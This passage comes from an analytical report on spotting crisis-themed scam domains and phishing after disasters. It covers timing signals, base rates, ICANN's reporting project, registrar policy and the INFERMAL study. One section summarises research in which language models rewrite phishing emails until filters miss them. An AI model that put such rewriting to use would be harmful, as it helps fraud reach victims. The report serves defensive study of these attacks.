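(0.2426 / 0.7574) / (0.2310 / 0.7690) ≈ 1.07

If a name had a 4% chance of being malicious before the keyword was considered, the keyword would raise that chance to 4.3%. The 4% in the worked example already describes names with a crisis word, so the keyword should not be counted again there.

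The true ratio could be 1 rather than 1.07, because differences in hosting alone could produce the whole gap. It could also be higher, because the fraud labels may include honest names that share a server address with a past offender. If 21.5% of honest names in both groups do, the measured rates would correspond to true malicious shares of about 3.5% for disaster names and 2% for all names, a ratio of about 1.75. Even then, more than 96% of disaster names would be harmless.

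### The "myvaccine" names

Bulk buying is a more specific signal than a burst, but it can also mislead. On 19 and 20 February 2021, Lloyd's team at ICANN saw around 110 registrations a day that began with "myvaccine", followed by the name of an American state, a close misspelling of it, or its two-letter abbreviation. These names caused the largest spike among the vaccine-related domains that outside services had reported as malicious.

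Lloyd thinks one of those services probably reacted to the registration pattern. When his team looked at the sites, it found only parked pages and no malicious behaviour. The buyer may have been a speculator who hoped to sell the names to state vaccination programmes.

The pattern deserved a closer look because phishers also buy in bulk. But the roughly 220 names made up about 1.7% of the pandemic-related names with at least one report in ICANN's data. A few more bulk purchases like this one could noticeably inflate an estimate of how much of a surge is malicious. ICANN limited the damage by having a person make the final decision before the team reported a name to its registrar. The registrars already had more reports than they could handle, and Lloyd warned that unreliable ones could do more harm than good.

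### Blocking the sites people need

In June 2020, Vyas, Sundara Raman and colleagues, in *Lost in Transmission*, tested access in more than 180 countries to 1,291 domains that search engines returned for common questions about COVID-19. Blocking was rare, at 0.20% to 0.34% of the sites on average. One surprise was Switzerland, which has little internet censorship but had the highest average blocking rate in one of their tests, 4.32%, for the 152 domains with "covid", "corona" or "korona" in the name. In one large Swiss network, at least one server blocked 82 of the 152.

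The main cause was commercial web filters, which had labelled the sites as phishing or malicious. Vyas and colleagues checked 46 sites that a Fortinet filter had blocked in Switzerland and Croatia. Fortinet's own service classed 42 as dangerous. Two other commercial filters classed 17 and 8 as risky, and the phishing scanner CheckPhish flagged none. Three of the researchers then visited every site and found a visible threat on only one, where a pop-up asked for card details.

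The one-in-46 figure probably understates the filter's usual precision, because sites near the top of search results are more likely to be legitimate than the average new domain. The researchers could also have missed a cloaked phishing page. But people were looking for these sites, so blocking them did more harm than blocking obscure ones would have.

The study does not establish why Fortinet labelled the sites as it did, but their newness may have contributed. Quad9, a service that refuses to look up domains on its blocklist, reported a rise in false positives on pandemic sites in its blog post *Help*. It explained that names registered in the last 30 days tend to raise suspicion, and advised honest organisations to put their pandemic pages on a domain they already had. A health department can do that, but a relief group formed the day after an earthquake has no existing domain to use.

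Social media companies make similar mistakes with posts. In March 2020, Facebook's automated systems blocked valid pandemic posts, which the company later restored, according to Sophos' *Facebook accidentally blocks genuine COVID-19 news*. The Washington Post's *Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West* describes more than 40 cases in 2024 in which Facebook removed posts about emergencies, some of which linked to a wildfire alert app. Timing may have played no part in these errors, but they show how a false alarm can keep an evacuation notice from the people who need it.

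Blocking an empty page does almost no harm, at least at first. Symantec's *Sample Results From Processing a Large Feed of Shady Covid-Type Domains* describes a check of 2,000 names from a list produced by a machine-learning system. Symantec had already confirmed 30 as malicious and judged 26 to be legitimate or probably so, a near-even split that its analyst compared to flipping a coin. Another 1,785 were placeholders or merely suspicious, and the analyst saw no harm in blocking the placeholders for the time being. He also expected more false positives as owners finished their sites. A block that is harmless at first may later hide a working donation page, so it should expire or trigger a new check.

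### Analysts' time and missed scams

Precision and the size of the surge both affect whether people can check every alarm. With a 4% malicious share, the second signal in the worked example would flag about 16 of the 212 names that followed the Venezuelan earthquake, and one person could check those in an afternoon. On the busiest day of the pandemic, with 5,543 new names, it would flag about 420. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 70 hours, or a day's work for about nine analysts.

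Analysts who see too many false alarms may also stop paying attention. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories that suggests most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though he notes that nobody had run such experiments in computer security. This likely loss of trust makes a detector's workload important, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises researchers to report how much work its false positives would create.

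Stricter rules reduce that work but miss more scams. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who published a free blocklist. The group generally listed a name automatically once ten or more VirusTotal scanners had flagged it. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 newly listed sites, most of which were no longer available. They found 26 cases of abuse and three legitimate sites, so about 90% of the clear cases were correctly listed.

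However, only 5.14% of the names that members submitted through the group's sharing platform made it onto the list, and only five of the 26 abusive sites had a pandemic theme. Waiting for ten scanners also loses most of the early warning from timing. A looser list from DomainTools had more pandemic-related abuse in a similar sample (6% against 2%), but 13% of its sites were legitimate, including one belonging to a welding equipment supplier in Wuhan.

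### Which responses can tolerate low precision

The precision a defender needs depends on what happens after an alarm. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) make this point about fake video and voice calls in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. Many false alarms may be acceptable if each one leads to a call back before a large transfer, but not if each one blocks a routine call. Checking mainly high-value requests, as they advise, would also raise the base rate of scams among the requests checked, and therefore the precision.

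A simple calculation makes the comparison concrete. Acting on alarms pays off if the losses it prevents on the real ones exceed the harm it does on the false ones. The break-even precision is:

harm per false alarm / (harm per false alarm + loss prevented per real alarm)

The table uses invented costs and assumes that each response prevents $1,000 in losses when the site is a scam.

| Response | Harm to an honest site | Break-even precision |
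|---|---|---|
| Hold messages that link to it for a day | $50 | 5% |
| Show visitors a warning | $100 | 9% |
| Block it for a month | $2,000 | 67% |
| Take it down | $9,000 | 90% |

With these costs, holding messages about every crisis-themed name would do slightly more harm than good, because precision is only 4%. Holding messages or warning people would be worthwhile for the names that the second signal flags, where precision is 37%. Blocking would be justified only with the third signal. Real costs vary widely, and a warning that people ignore prevents much less than $1,000 of harm. Having an analyst look more closely does not harm the site, so the main limit is staff time.

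Domain Watch, a system run by Britain's domain registry, Nominet, suspends newly registered names that look like phishing risks until the buyer passes further checks. It suspended 5,006 names in a year, almost double the previous year's number, and 558 buyers later passed. By 28 October 2020, Nominet had also put 3,811 pandemic-related names on hold, of which 1,568 had passed the checks and gone live, according to Computer Weekly. It had suspended only eight for criminal activity.

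If those eight were the only scams, precision was about 0.2%, too low to justify blocking the names permanently. The true figure is probably higher. More than 2,200 other names had neither gone live nor been linked to a crime, and some of their buyers may have been scammers who gave up when Nominet asked questions. Others may have been speculators who lost interest.

Delays can also do harm, especially in email. *CyberCane* (2026) notes that a false alarm at a hospital can hold up an appointment reminder or a prescription notice. It describes a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and sets its filter to allow 100 false alarms. On mail that differed from the mail used to set the threshold, the number could reach about 2,000. The classifiers could still distinguish phishing from ordinary mail well, but the threshold was wrong for the new mail. An emergency quickly changes what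 people write about, so a threshold set in a calm month could fail too.

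## Does timing still work when the text is fluent and new?

Timing still mostly works, because fluent text barely affects signals such as a domain's registration date or a sudden flood of messages. Filters that judge wording are affected more. In recent tests, AI rewriting lowered the performance of some by a few percentage points and caused others to miss most of the phishing. The main weakness of timing, which predates AI, is that many scams use old domains, hijacked accounts, free hosting, social media or the phone, where outsiders often can't see when anything started.

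### What filters take from the text

Mail filters have long looked for clumsy writing, such as spelling mistakes and odd grammar. They also compare messages, so once a recipient reports one copy of a scam, a filter can block the others. And they learn phrases common in past phishing, such as "verify your account", from large collections of sorted mail.

A language model makes almost no spelling mistakes and can write a different message for every recipient, so there may be no repeated copies to block. Phishing vocabulary is harder to remove because a message still has to ask for something, but a model can ask politely and without the usual alarm words.

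*PiMRef* (2025), which proposes a detector that checks the sender's claimed identity, argues that attackers can always change their emails more easily than defenders can update their filters. A filter trained on old mail then misses new phishing and wrongly flags legitimate messages.

### Phishing filters against AI-written mail

The clearest tests have a model rewrite phishing emails that a filter already catches, then run the filter again. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* (2026), a university research poster, rewriting phishing as polished business email cut the detection rate from 99.7% to 88.0%. That is still high, but the filter would miss 120 of every 1,000 phishing emails instead of three. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) reports smaller losses, with accuracy falling by 6.1 and 5.3 percentage points for two simple statistical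 classifiers and 3.2 points for GPT-4.

In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran five academic and five industrial detectors on public email collections without retraining them. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written than on human-written mail. The best, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The two kinds of mail came from different collections, so AI may not account for all of the drop.

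Two further experiments by Chen's team avoid that problem. SecureNet scored 0.74 on a model's rewrites of 1,600 phishing messages when the model mostly swapped in synonyms, and 0.46 when it rewrote the same messages more freely. When the team gave several models the same instructions, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote but did much better against some of the others. A filter's performance against one model is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against another.

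*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo on 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. Gmail and Outlook let more of them through than Yahoo did. The researchers then trained a classifier on 60 measures of writing style, such as the number of commands, and it reached 96% accuracy. On the DeepSeek mail in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, the classifier caught 87.8% of the phishing, but its overall score was only 0.20, so it probably flagged a lot of legitimate mail too.

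After free rewriting, the phishing that the two best detectors missed mentioned logins or accounts 36 to 38 percentage points less often than the phishing they caught, and it asked for personal information less often. A fake charity appeal needs no login, so these detectors would probably do worse on donation scams than on fake bank alerts, but the benchmark did not test that.

Phishing filters also become outdated. In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 100 phishing detection papers they examined relied on the same eight collections, largely English emails from before 2010. Detectors trained and tested on the same collection were nearly perfect. The team then had a model write 16,616 emails in three languages, half of them phishing, and the detectors did much worse. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) reported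 a drop of up to 40 percentage points for older types of detector. Newer topics, more languages and AI writing all contributed, since a model wrote the legitimate emails as well.

At least one test shows no loss. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), a classifier that first cleans up the text caught all 88 AI-written phishing emails. The researchers had discarded about 200 others, mostly because they were unconvincing. Catching all 88 is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. The sample contained no legitimate mail, so the test didn't measure false alarms.

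Language models can filter phishing, but they may struggle in some of the languages that matter in a foreign disaster. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In English, Claude wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails, and 66.7% of the emails it flagged were phishing. In Bangla, those figures were 30.6% and 14.8%. The published percentages imply a test of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the false alarm rates are more reliable than the catch rates. Newer models may do better in both languages.

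### Would it help to spot the AI?

If AI-written phishing gets past filters, defenders could try to detect that the text is AI-written. An AI-text detector scores each passage, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. *Who Writes What* (2025) shows how much that choice matters. With a threshold of 0.5, eight open detectors wrongly flagged from 0% to 99.3% of human-written texts.

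Setting a detector's threshold on known human text helps only while new text resembles it. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of human documents and then altered the documents. After paraphrasing, three detectors flagged between 14% and 20%. Adding invisible characters raised the rate to 62% for Binoculars and 98% for a simpler detector. Another detector, RADAR, never exceeded 3% under any alteration. Genuine notices can pick up invisible characters when someone copies text from a web page, so these errors can occur without an attacker.

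Some commercial detectors make few mistakes on ordinary text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT's release, and both rarely labelled one as AI. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts, and Pangram's rose sharply when they counted "mixed". Mixed text is the hard case in practice, because both scammers and honest writers use AI to polish their writing.

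People writing in a second language may face more false alarms. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After AI had improved the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made them look more human. Schnell cautions that these results may not apply to current detectors. If they do, relief groups appealing in English after an earthquake abroad would be among the first to have genuine appeals flagged.

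Running a second detector helps less than one might expect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used Pangram and Binoculars to study ordinary web pages and found that AI texts that one detector recognised easily tended to be easy for the other, so the two are likely to miss many of the same texts.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't reliably identify scams, because honest senders use AI too. After Hurricane Isaias reached the US Gulf Coast in October 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic of where high winds might strike. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that the graphic was inaccurate. Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that the practice is probably already pervasive. A filter that blocked AI text would block some real warnings,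 and a factual error in a warning doesn't prove fraud.

Suppose a detector always identifies AI-written text correctly, and after a disaster AI writes 51% of scam messages and 30% of honest ones, a ratio of 1.7. If 4% of all messages are scams, a message flagged as AI-written has only a 6.6% chance of being a scam. If honest groups use AI as often as scammers do, the chance stays at 4%.

AI also makes legitimate email look more like phishing. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly emails used persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or a friendly tone. Among human-written emails, phishing scored higher than legitimate email on every combination they reported. Among AI-written emails, the gap largely disappeared, and for most combinations AI had raised the scores of legitimate email more than those of phishing.

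### Signals that do not depend on wording

Better writing changes only the message. A scammer still has to obtain a domain or some other place to host the page, send the lure and collect the money, and each step leaves traces that can be dated.

Personalised text can make the shared parts of a campaign easier to see. In the Braunschweig experiment, each of 3,310 people received a different email, but Czybik and colleagues assumed that an attacker would still reuse sending domains across victims to avoid registering too many. This is probably because of the cost. Writing all the emails took a budget of about $150, while a separate domain for each recipient, at a dollar each, would cost another $3,310. A mail provider can therefore still group the messages by domain.

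The sender's address can also reveal more than the text. In Bitaab and colleagues' data, 0.43% of phishing emails had a pandemic keyword in the sending address, about 20 times the share with one in the subject or text. Even so, searching addresses for these keywords would have found few of the emails.

Payment details are the clue least affected by how a scam is worded. When Mia and colleagues examined Ukraine-themed scam sites by hand, most showed a cryptocurrency wallet or a bank account, usually a personal one, in plain text. Many of the honest fundraisers in their sample used the accounts of vetted organisations. A personal account is only a warning sign, though, because a small volunteer group may have no other kind. Several scam sites also shared a page design, which suggests that one group ran them.

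### How scams escape timing signals

Scammers can get around a check for new domains by using ones that already exist, as they did for 44% of the pandemic-themed phishing domains that Bitaab and colleagues examined. Capable chatbots were not yet public in early 2020, so scammers did this without AI.

Hijacked accounts have the same effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Code Used in Phishing Campaign Blocked by Microsoft* reports that the attackers in the AI-assisted campaign Microsoft detected in August 2025 sent their emails from a small business's compromised account, so the age of the sender's domain was no help. But each message was addressed to the sender, with the real targets hidden, and carried an image file made to look like a PDF. A mail provider can spot these features however well the attackers write.

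Free hosting hides a page behind someone else's domain, as with one of the Texas flood pages that Apostol lists. If the host uses one security certificate for all its customers, the certificate logs won't show the new page either.

Scams on social media, on crowdfunding sites and by phone still have a starting time, but only the platform or the phone company can see it. Timing could work well for detecting these scams, but researchers who rely on public data about internet domains can't measure how well.

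Even counting new domains depends partly on words. It finds names that contain a place or a disaster, so it misses a fake charity with a general name. AI makes it easy to think of such names, but people can also do so quickly without it.

### Does AI change the timing itself?

If AI helped scammers launch attacks sooner after registering a domain, defenders would have less warning. Researchers have measured how much faster AI writes a lure, but not whether it shortens the time between registering a domain and reaching the first victim. Most attack domains surface more than a week after registration. If AI cut that delay to a few hours, a daily list of newly registered domains would often arrive too late.

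Automated set-up could make scams easier or harder to link. A program that buys domain names and builds pages in one run may make the purchases seconds apart and produce nearly identical sites. According to Microsoft's own AI tool, the code in the August 2025 campaign was too complex and wordy for a person to have written from scratch, so AI can leave recognisable traces. This is only one case, and it concerns code rather than timing.

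A program can also vary its output. Among the Ukraine-themed sites, the group with the most scams had very small home pages, but AI can easily fill out a page, which would probably weaken that clue. No study cited here compares the traces of AI-run and hand-run scam operations, so both possibilities are inferences.

Small campaigns may never produce a visible burst. Suppose AI lets a gang put up three sites after each of 40 small disasters, registering 120 names in all. Three more names in a day would rarely set off the monitor in the earlier example, which raised an alarm above 13 matching names a day. Each set would also be too small for the batch method of Cheadle and colleagues, which ignores groups of fewer than ten. This example uses invented numbers, since nobody has counted such campaigns. A mail provider could still connect the sites if they shared a payment account or a sending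 pattern.

### Comparing the signals

The table separates the effect of fluent writing from the effect of an offender who knows what defenders look for. The ratings are judgements, and the last column gives the basis for each.

| Signal | Loss to fluent AI text | Loss to an offender who adapts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Moderate to large | Large, because rewriting costs cents | Measured on test emails, not on mail from an emergency |
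| Registration dates and bursts | Very small | Large, because older domains, free hosting and phone calls avoid them | Avoidance measured in 2020; effect of AI inferred |
| Sending patterns | Small | Moderate, because an offender can send more slowly and from more accounts, but reaches fewer people while the story is in the news | One documented campaign; the rest inferred |
| Shared domains, servers and page designs | Small | Moderate, because separate ones for each victim cost money | Inferred from costs |
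| Sender identity | Small | Moderate, because a hijacked account has a real identity | One benchmark and one documented campaign |
| Payment route | None | Smallest, because each new account needs an owner and time to open | Inferred; banks hold the data |

Payment signals will probably hold up best against both kinds of pressure, but they appear late, sometimes only when a victim is about to pay. Domain registration dates appear first and are the easiest for offenders to get around, although hacking a site takes skill, an old domain usually costs more than a new one, and a page on free hosting looks less official than one with its own domain name.

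### Combining signals and testing them on later data

Toth and colleagues tested how much better language models detect phishing when they see more than an email's text. They gave two models 23,100 emails, most of them AI-written variants of real messages, once with only the subject and body and once with the sender, links and attachment names as well. With the extra details, the number of legitimate emails that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged as phishing fell from 398 to 215, and the number of phishing emails it missed fell from 33 to 13. Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, still missed 882 phishing emails with the extra details, down from 1,190.

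These gains are probably overstated. A model had invented the missing links and attachments for most of the emails, following rules that gave phishing only deceptive or made-up domains and let honest mail use official ones. The extra details therefore separated the two groups partly by design, and an attacker with a hijacked account would not be bound by those rules. The extra details also made both models worse at recognising ordinary spam. With them, however, Gemini correctly classed as honest an email that an old public collection had labelled phishing. The researchers found that a scientist at an MIT laboratory had sent it.

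Checking a sender's identity works poorly without good sender data. In the benchmark by Chen's team, the *PiMRef* detector scored 0.08 on both human-written and AI-written mail. AI text made almost no difference, but the detector was barely better than guessing. The low score may be because many public email collections leave out the sender details it needs.

The experiment by Toth's team supports adding sender and link data, but it does not test timing because it did not include registration dates or sending times. Pajola's team showed how much a detector's performance can drop on newer mail, but their emails had no real sending history. A direct test would train a detector on messages and domains from one emergency, such as the Venezuelan earthquake of June 2026, and run it on those from a later one, such as the Colombian earthquake of August. Running the detector with and without the message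 text would show how much the wording still adds. The test set would need legitimate relief appeals from the same days.

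## What can defenders do with early warning?

Early warning gives defenders time for simple, reversible steps, such as asking the buyer of a domain name for identification, delaying a message or holding a payment. It is rarely strong enough evidence on its own to justify taking a site down. In 2020, registries held thousands of pandemic-themed domain names until the buyers identified themselves, but most registrars and governments acted around the peak of the surge or later. Some of the most promising measures, such as publishing the official address for aid before a disaster, don't require anyone to recognise a scam.

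### Who can act, and when

Each defender sees only part of a scam. The table lists steps that fit what each one can see.

| Who | First hours | First week | First months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrars and registries | Ask buyers of crisis-themed names for identification | Check the other names of any buyer caught phishing | Make bulk purchases dearer and limit automated ones |
| Mail and browser providers | Delay messages that link to very new domains | Warn about confirmed scam pages | Reset filters that the emergency has skewed |
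| Banks and payment firms | Hold first payments to newly opened accounts | Recall payments after victims report them | Trace the money |
| Crowdfunding sites, social media and free hosts | Check who opened each new appeal | Withhold payouts until organisers prove who they are | Give account records to investigators |
| Governments | Publish the official address for aid | Warn about scams that people have reported | Prosecute, and test whether the warnings worked |
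| Charities | Put the appeal on their existing site | Report impostors | Prepare pages for the next emergency |

After the Texas floods of July 2025, BforeAI advised defenders to automatically block new crisis-themed domains or open them in a sandbox, an isolated system where a harmful page can do no damage. The sandbox is the better choice because most such domains are harmless. According to Security Boulevard's *During Deadly Floods, Central Texas Hit with Online Scams*, most of the domains BforeAI found suspicious were on free page builders, and some sent visitors to Telegram or WhatsApp bots. The companies running those services could act on such pages sooner than a registrar could.

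### ICANN's reporting project

During the pandemic, ICANN's technical office built a system called DNSTICR to find malicious pandemic-themed names and report them to registrars. Lloyd describes how it works:

1. A program searches the zone files of generic endings for new names that contain a listed word. The team kept extending the list, for example with the names of vaccine makers and translations into other scripts. For each new word, it also searched back to the start of the project.
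2. The program looks for reports of phishing or malware in VirusTotal, AlienVault OTX, PhishTank and Google Safe Browsing. The team chose sources with some public access so that registrars could check the evidence.
3. If the evidence is credible, the team adds the registrar's abuse contact, the hosting details and, where useful, a screenshot.
4. A person decides whether to send the report. Names that have nothing to do with the pandemic drop out here, even if they are malicious.
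5. The registrar decides whether to suspend the name.

ICANN (2022) reported that by May 2022 it had used 579 search terms and examined 438,819 domain names, of which 23,452 seemed to be active and malicious. Murphy (2022), in *ICANN reports shocking increase in pandemic scams*, compared this with the 12,860 names flagged by August 2021 and could not tell whether abuse had grown or the longer list of search terms had caught more of it. The share of names flagged fell from 6.1% in the earlier data to 5.3% in May 2022, so the higher count mostly reflects a larger pool of names.

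ICANN's announcement doesn't give the number of domain names that registrars suspended, so the project's effect on victims is unknown. By the time Lloyd's team had enough evidence to report a name, a registrar or host had often already dealt with it, so the team sent no report. The team saw new names early but had to wait for other people to report them. The project probably helped registrars mainly by giving them evidence they could act on, rather than by warning them sooner.

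In March 2022 ICANN began adding terms for the war in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian, Russian, Polish and other languages, to its existing system for monitoring domain names. People had already registered more than a thousand Ukraine-themed domain names in the first week of the war. A word list prepared in advance, with blanks for the name of a country or a storm, could have shortened the delay.

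### What registrars and registries did in 2020

On 20 March 2020 New York's attorney general wrote to six large registrars and hosting companies, including GoDaddy and Namecheap, asking them to block the rapid registration of virus-related domain names, among other steps. All six pledged to cooperate, according to NDTV.

In the days before 26 March 2020, Namecheap removed words such as "coronavirus" and "vaccine" from its search tool, so customers could no longer automatically buy domain names containing them. Domain Incite's *Namecheap and others banning coronavirus domains* (2020) reports that people with a legitimate purpose could still phone customer service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Domain Registrars Take Action Against Fraudulent COVID-19 Websites*, Tucows sent all "covid" and "corona" names for manual review, while GoDaddy removed fraudulent sites after people reported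 them. Krebs on Security reported in April 2020 that ICANN had urged registrars to do more but had not required any specific action.

These steps came when the surge was already near its peak, which fell between 20 March and 4 April, depending on the count. The press reports don't show how many fraudulent names the new rules stopped.

Courts can move quickly, but only against one site at a time. The US Justice Department sued the anonymous owner of a site selling a supposed coronavirus medical kit on a Saturday. By Sunday it had an order that made Namecheap disable the site's domain name, according to Domain Incite's *US officials gunning for coronavirus domains*.

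Two European registries went further and asked buyers to prove they were legitimate. Nominet, which runs .uk, told Computer Weekly that a small delay was reasonable for a responsible registry. In March 2020 it had put more than 180 names on hold, and it thought buyers who did not reply very probably had bad intentions. Its later figures give little support for that view, since by late October it had held thousands of pandemic-related names but suspended only eight for criminal activity.

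EURid, which runs .eu, checked existing names as well as new ones. Owners had to confirm their identity and declare that they had registered the name in good faith. EURid's *Update on COVID-related domain name checks* (2020) reports that 3,489 names registered from January until April 2020 contained a listed keyword, and that EURid suspended 1,709 of them (49%) because the owners did not meet these requirements. In ICANN's data, at most about 6% of pandemic names had any report of phishing or malware. Unless .eu was very different, most of the 1,709 were probably speculators' names or abandoned projects.

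From April to September, EURid also delayed 4,656 new domain names, and by 5 October it had finished checking 24.8% of them. The delay did speculators little harm, but a volunteer group that missed an email could have gone without its site for months. Registries could reduce that harm by telephoning buyers whose domain names suggest a relief effort.

### What attracts phishers to a registrar

The ICANN-funded study *INFERMAL* is the best evidence on this question and the source of the 49% and 401% figures that Rose and Aaron cite. It covers 14,474 phishing domains that criminals registered through 31 registrars and that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. The researchers recorded 73 features of the registrars and domain endings, then estimated how the number of malicious domains changed with each feature, holding the others constant.

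| Feature | Associated change in malicious names |
|---|---|
| A discount of $1 | 49% more |
| A regular price $1 lower | 6.6% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Automated purchases or account creation | 401% more |
| Payment in cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Payment by bank transfer | 74% fewer |
| Restrictions on who may buy | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
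| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |

ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) stresses that these are associations. In the last row, for example, free certificates are unlikely to be what drives phishers away, because phishers need certificates too. Registrars that offer them probably differ in some other way. The other rows may also reflect such differences, although it is easy to see why a phisher would avoid an identity check.

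A second model compared the malicious names with about 15,400 harmless ones to find which features attract phishers more than other customers. The effects were much smaller. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a name was malicious by 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by about 19%. Discounts therefore seem to attract honest buyers almost as strongly as phishers.

How well identity checks work also depends on who runs them. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require them, but .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused domain endings, according to ICANN. Criminals can also use stolen identities to pass the checks.

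Faster takedown seemed to deter almost no attackers. Registrars that removed malicious domain names sooner after blocklisting had about as many of them as slower registrars. The researchers suggest that even a short attack can be profitable, which fits Oest and colleagues' finding that the average campaign lasted 21 hours. Reporting names to registrars did not speed up removal either. The 768 names the researchers reported stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for the others, perhaps because registrars already follow the same blocklists.

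This result is weaker than it looks because the team kept only domain names that a registrar or registry disabled within a month. A registrar that ignored every report would not appear in the data, so the study cannot show whether phishers prefer such registrars. Takedowns may also protect later victims even if they do not discourage the next attack.

### Making bulk buying expensive

If a registrar sells domain names for $1 each, a gang pays $300 for 300 of them. A flat price of $10 would raise that to $3,000, but volunteers would also pay ten times as much. A price that rises with the number of names bought targets the gang better. If the first five names cost $1 each and every further name costs $20, the gang pays $5,905, while a volunteer who buys one name still pays $1.

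The gang could open 60 accounts and buy five names from each, which brings its cost back to $300. ICANN reports that when registrars limited discounts to new customers, attackers created many accounts automatically. So rising prices would need to be combined with limits on automated account creation. ICANN suggests restricting automated access to customers the registrar has checked, and some registrars already do this.

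Buyers can also move to other domain endings. An earlier study cited in *INFERMAL* found that spammers did this after the .cn registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements. A rule would therefore need to cover most cheap endings at once. Interisle, Rose and Aaron's firm, writes in CircleID that it found abuse at 88% of accredited registrars, but that malicious registrations were highly concentrated at certain companies. Action by those companies would matter most at first.

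Higher prices would do little to stop a scammer who needs only one domain name for a fake relief fund. Nearly half of the phishing domains in *INFERMAL* cost $2 or less, but one that imitated the US Postal Service cost $69. *INFERMAL* suggests that price may matter less to criminals who have stolen credit cards.

### The rules on domain abuse

Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars and registries for generic domain endings to act when they have good evidence of abuse. The contracts define abuse as malware, botnets (networks of infected computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to false sites), and spam that delivers any of these. A fake charity that collects donations without stealing passwords or card details may fall outside that definition. Registries for country endings such as .uk set their own rules.

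A company or the Red Cross can use ICANN's dispute procedures against a domain name that copies its brand, but nobody holds trademark rights to an earthquake's name, so nobody can file such a complaint against a domain that mentions only the disaster. Registrars can only ask the buyers of these domains who they are and what they plan to do.

The current contracts also don't require a registrar that confirms a phishing site to check the same customer's other names. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), a draft from the body that makes policy for generic domain endings, would require that check. Registrars could use account details, shared servers, naming patterns and the timing of registrations to decide which names belong together. They would have to act "promptly", with no fixed deadline, and would not have to look beyond their own customers. A prediction that someone may misuse a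 name would not be enough to require a check.

Under the draft, timing would matter only after a first confirmed case. That limits false alarms but gives up the earliest warning. The GNSO's council and ICANN's board must still approve the proposal. Commenters broadly supported the checks but asked for safeguards against weak links between names, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*. Limits on automated access for new customers, which GNSO (2025) had also listed as a priority, will go through a separate process.

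ICANN's researchers tested the idea on generic domain names that blocklists caught in one week of September 2025. Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* reports that 56.4% of the malicious names had at least one linked name. The method found only 4.6% of them before the blocklists did, mainly because many registries sent ICANN their data once a week. With a 30-minute delay, it would have found about 10%. Registrars see their own sales immediately, so they could do better than ICANN.

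One campaign supplied many of the extra domain names. For each malicious domain on free blocklists, the strictest method found an average of 4.39 linked domains that no list yet included, but only 0.99 without that campaign. OSIR's *ICANN* (2026), a registrar's blog post, also objects that the signals look much like ordinary automation.

### Do public warnings come in time?

In early 2020, most American warnings about pandemic scams came too late. Bitaab and colleagues collected news reports and official announcements about these scams from Google News. The Securities and Exchange Commission issued the first federal warning on 4 February, but few others followed until early March. Government announcements increased only after the number of phishing victims had peaked in March.

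Earlier warnings about the virus might not have prevented much of that peak. Only about 0.5% of the phishing sites in the same study had pandemic content, so a notice about fake cures would have applied to almost none of them. A general reminder that phishing was rising would have been more useful.

Officials can prepare for events they see coming. Georgia's attorney general warned residents before Hurricane Isaias arrived, while Hawaiʻi officials issued their warning, which Maui Now published, after Hurricane Lowell had already caused damage. Officials can also plan around fixed dates. The FTC's *How to avoid charity scams when donating this Giving Tuesday* (2026) appeared the day before the event. Elections and the start of hurricane season are predictable too, but earthquakes are not. Registrations of Venezuela-related domain names peaked one day after the earthquakes there, so a warning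 written from scratch would almost certainly have missed the peak. Agencies could keep a general text ready in several languages and add only the place name.

It is unclear whether early warnings work better. None of the warnings mentioned here came with a test of its effect, and a lack of reported scams after a warning is weak evidence that it worked, because many victims never complain. A state could test this by sending its notice to a random half of its counties before hurricane season and to the other half afterwards. If a storm hit both groups, the state could survey survivors about scams and losses. Surveys would be better than complaint counts because a warning that teaches people where to complain could raise the count while reducing fraud.

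### Measures that do not depend on spotting the scam

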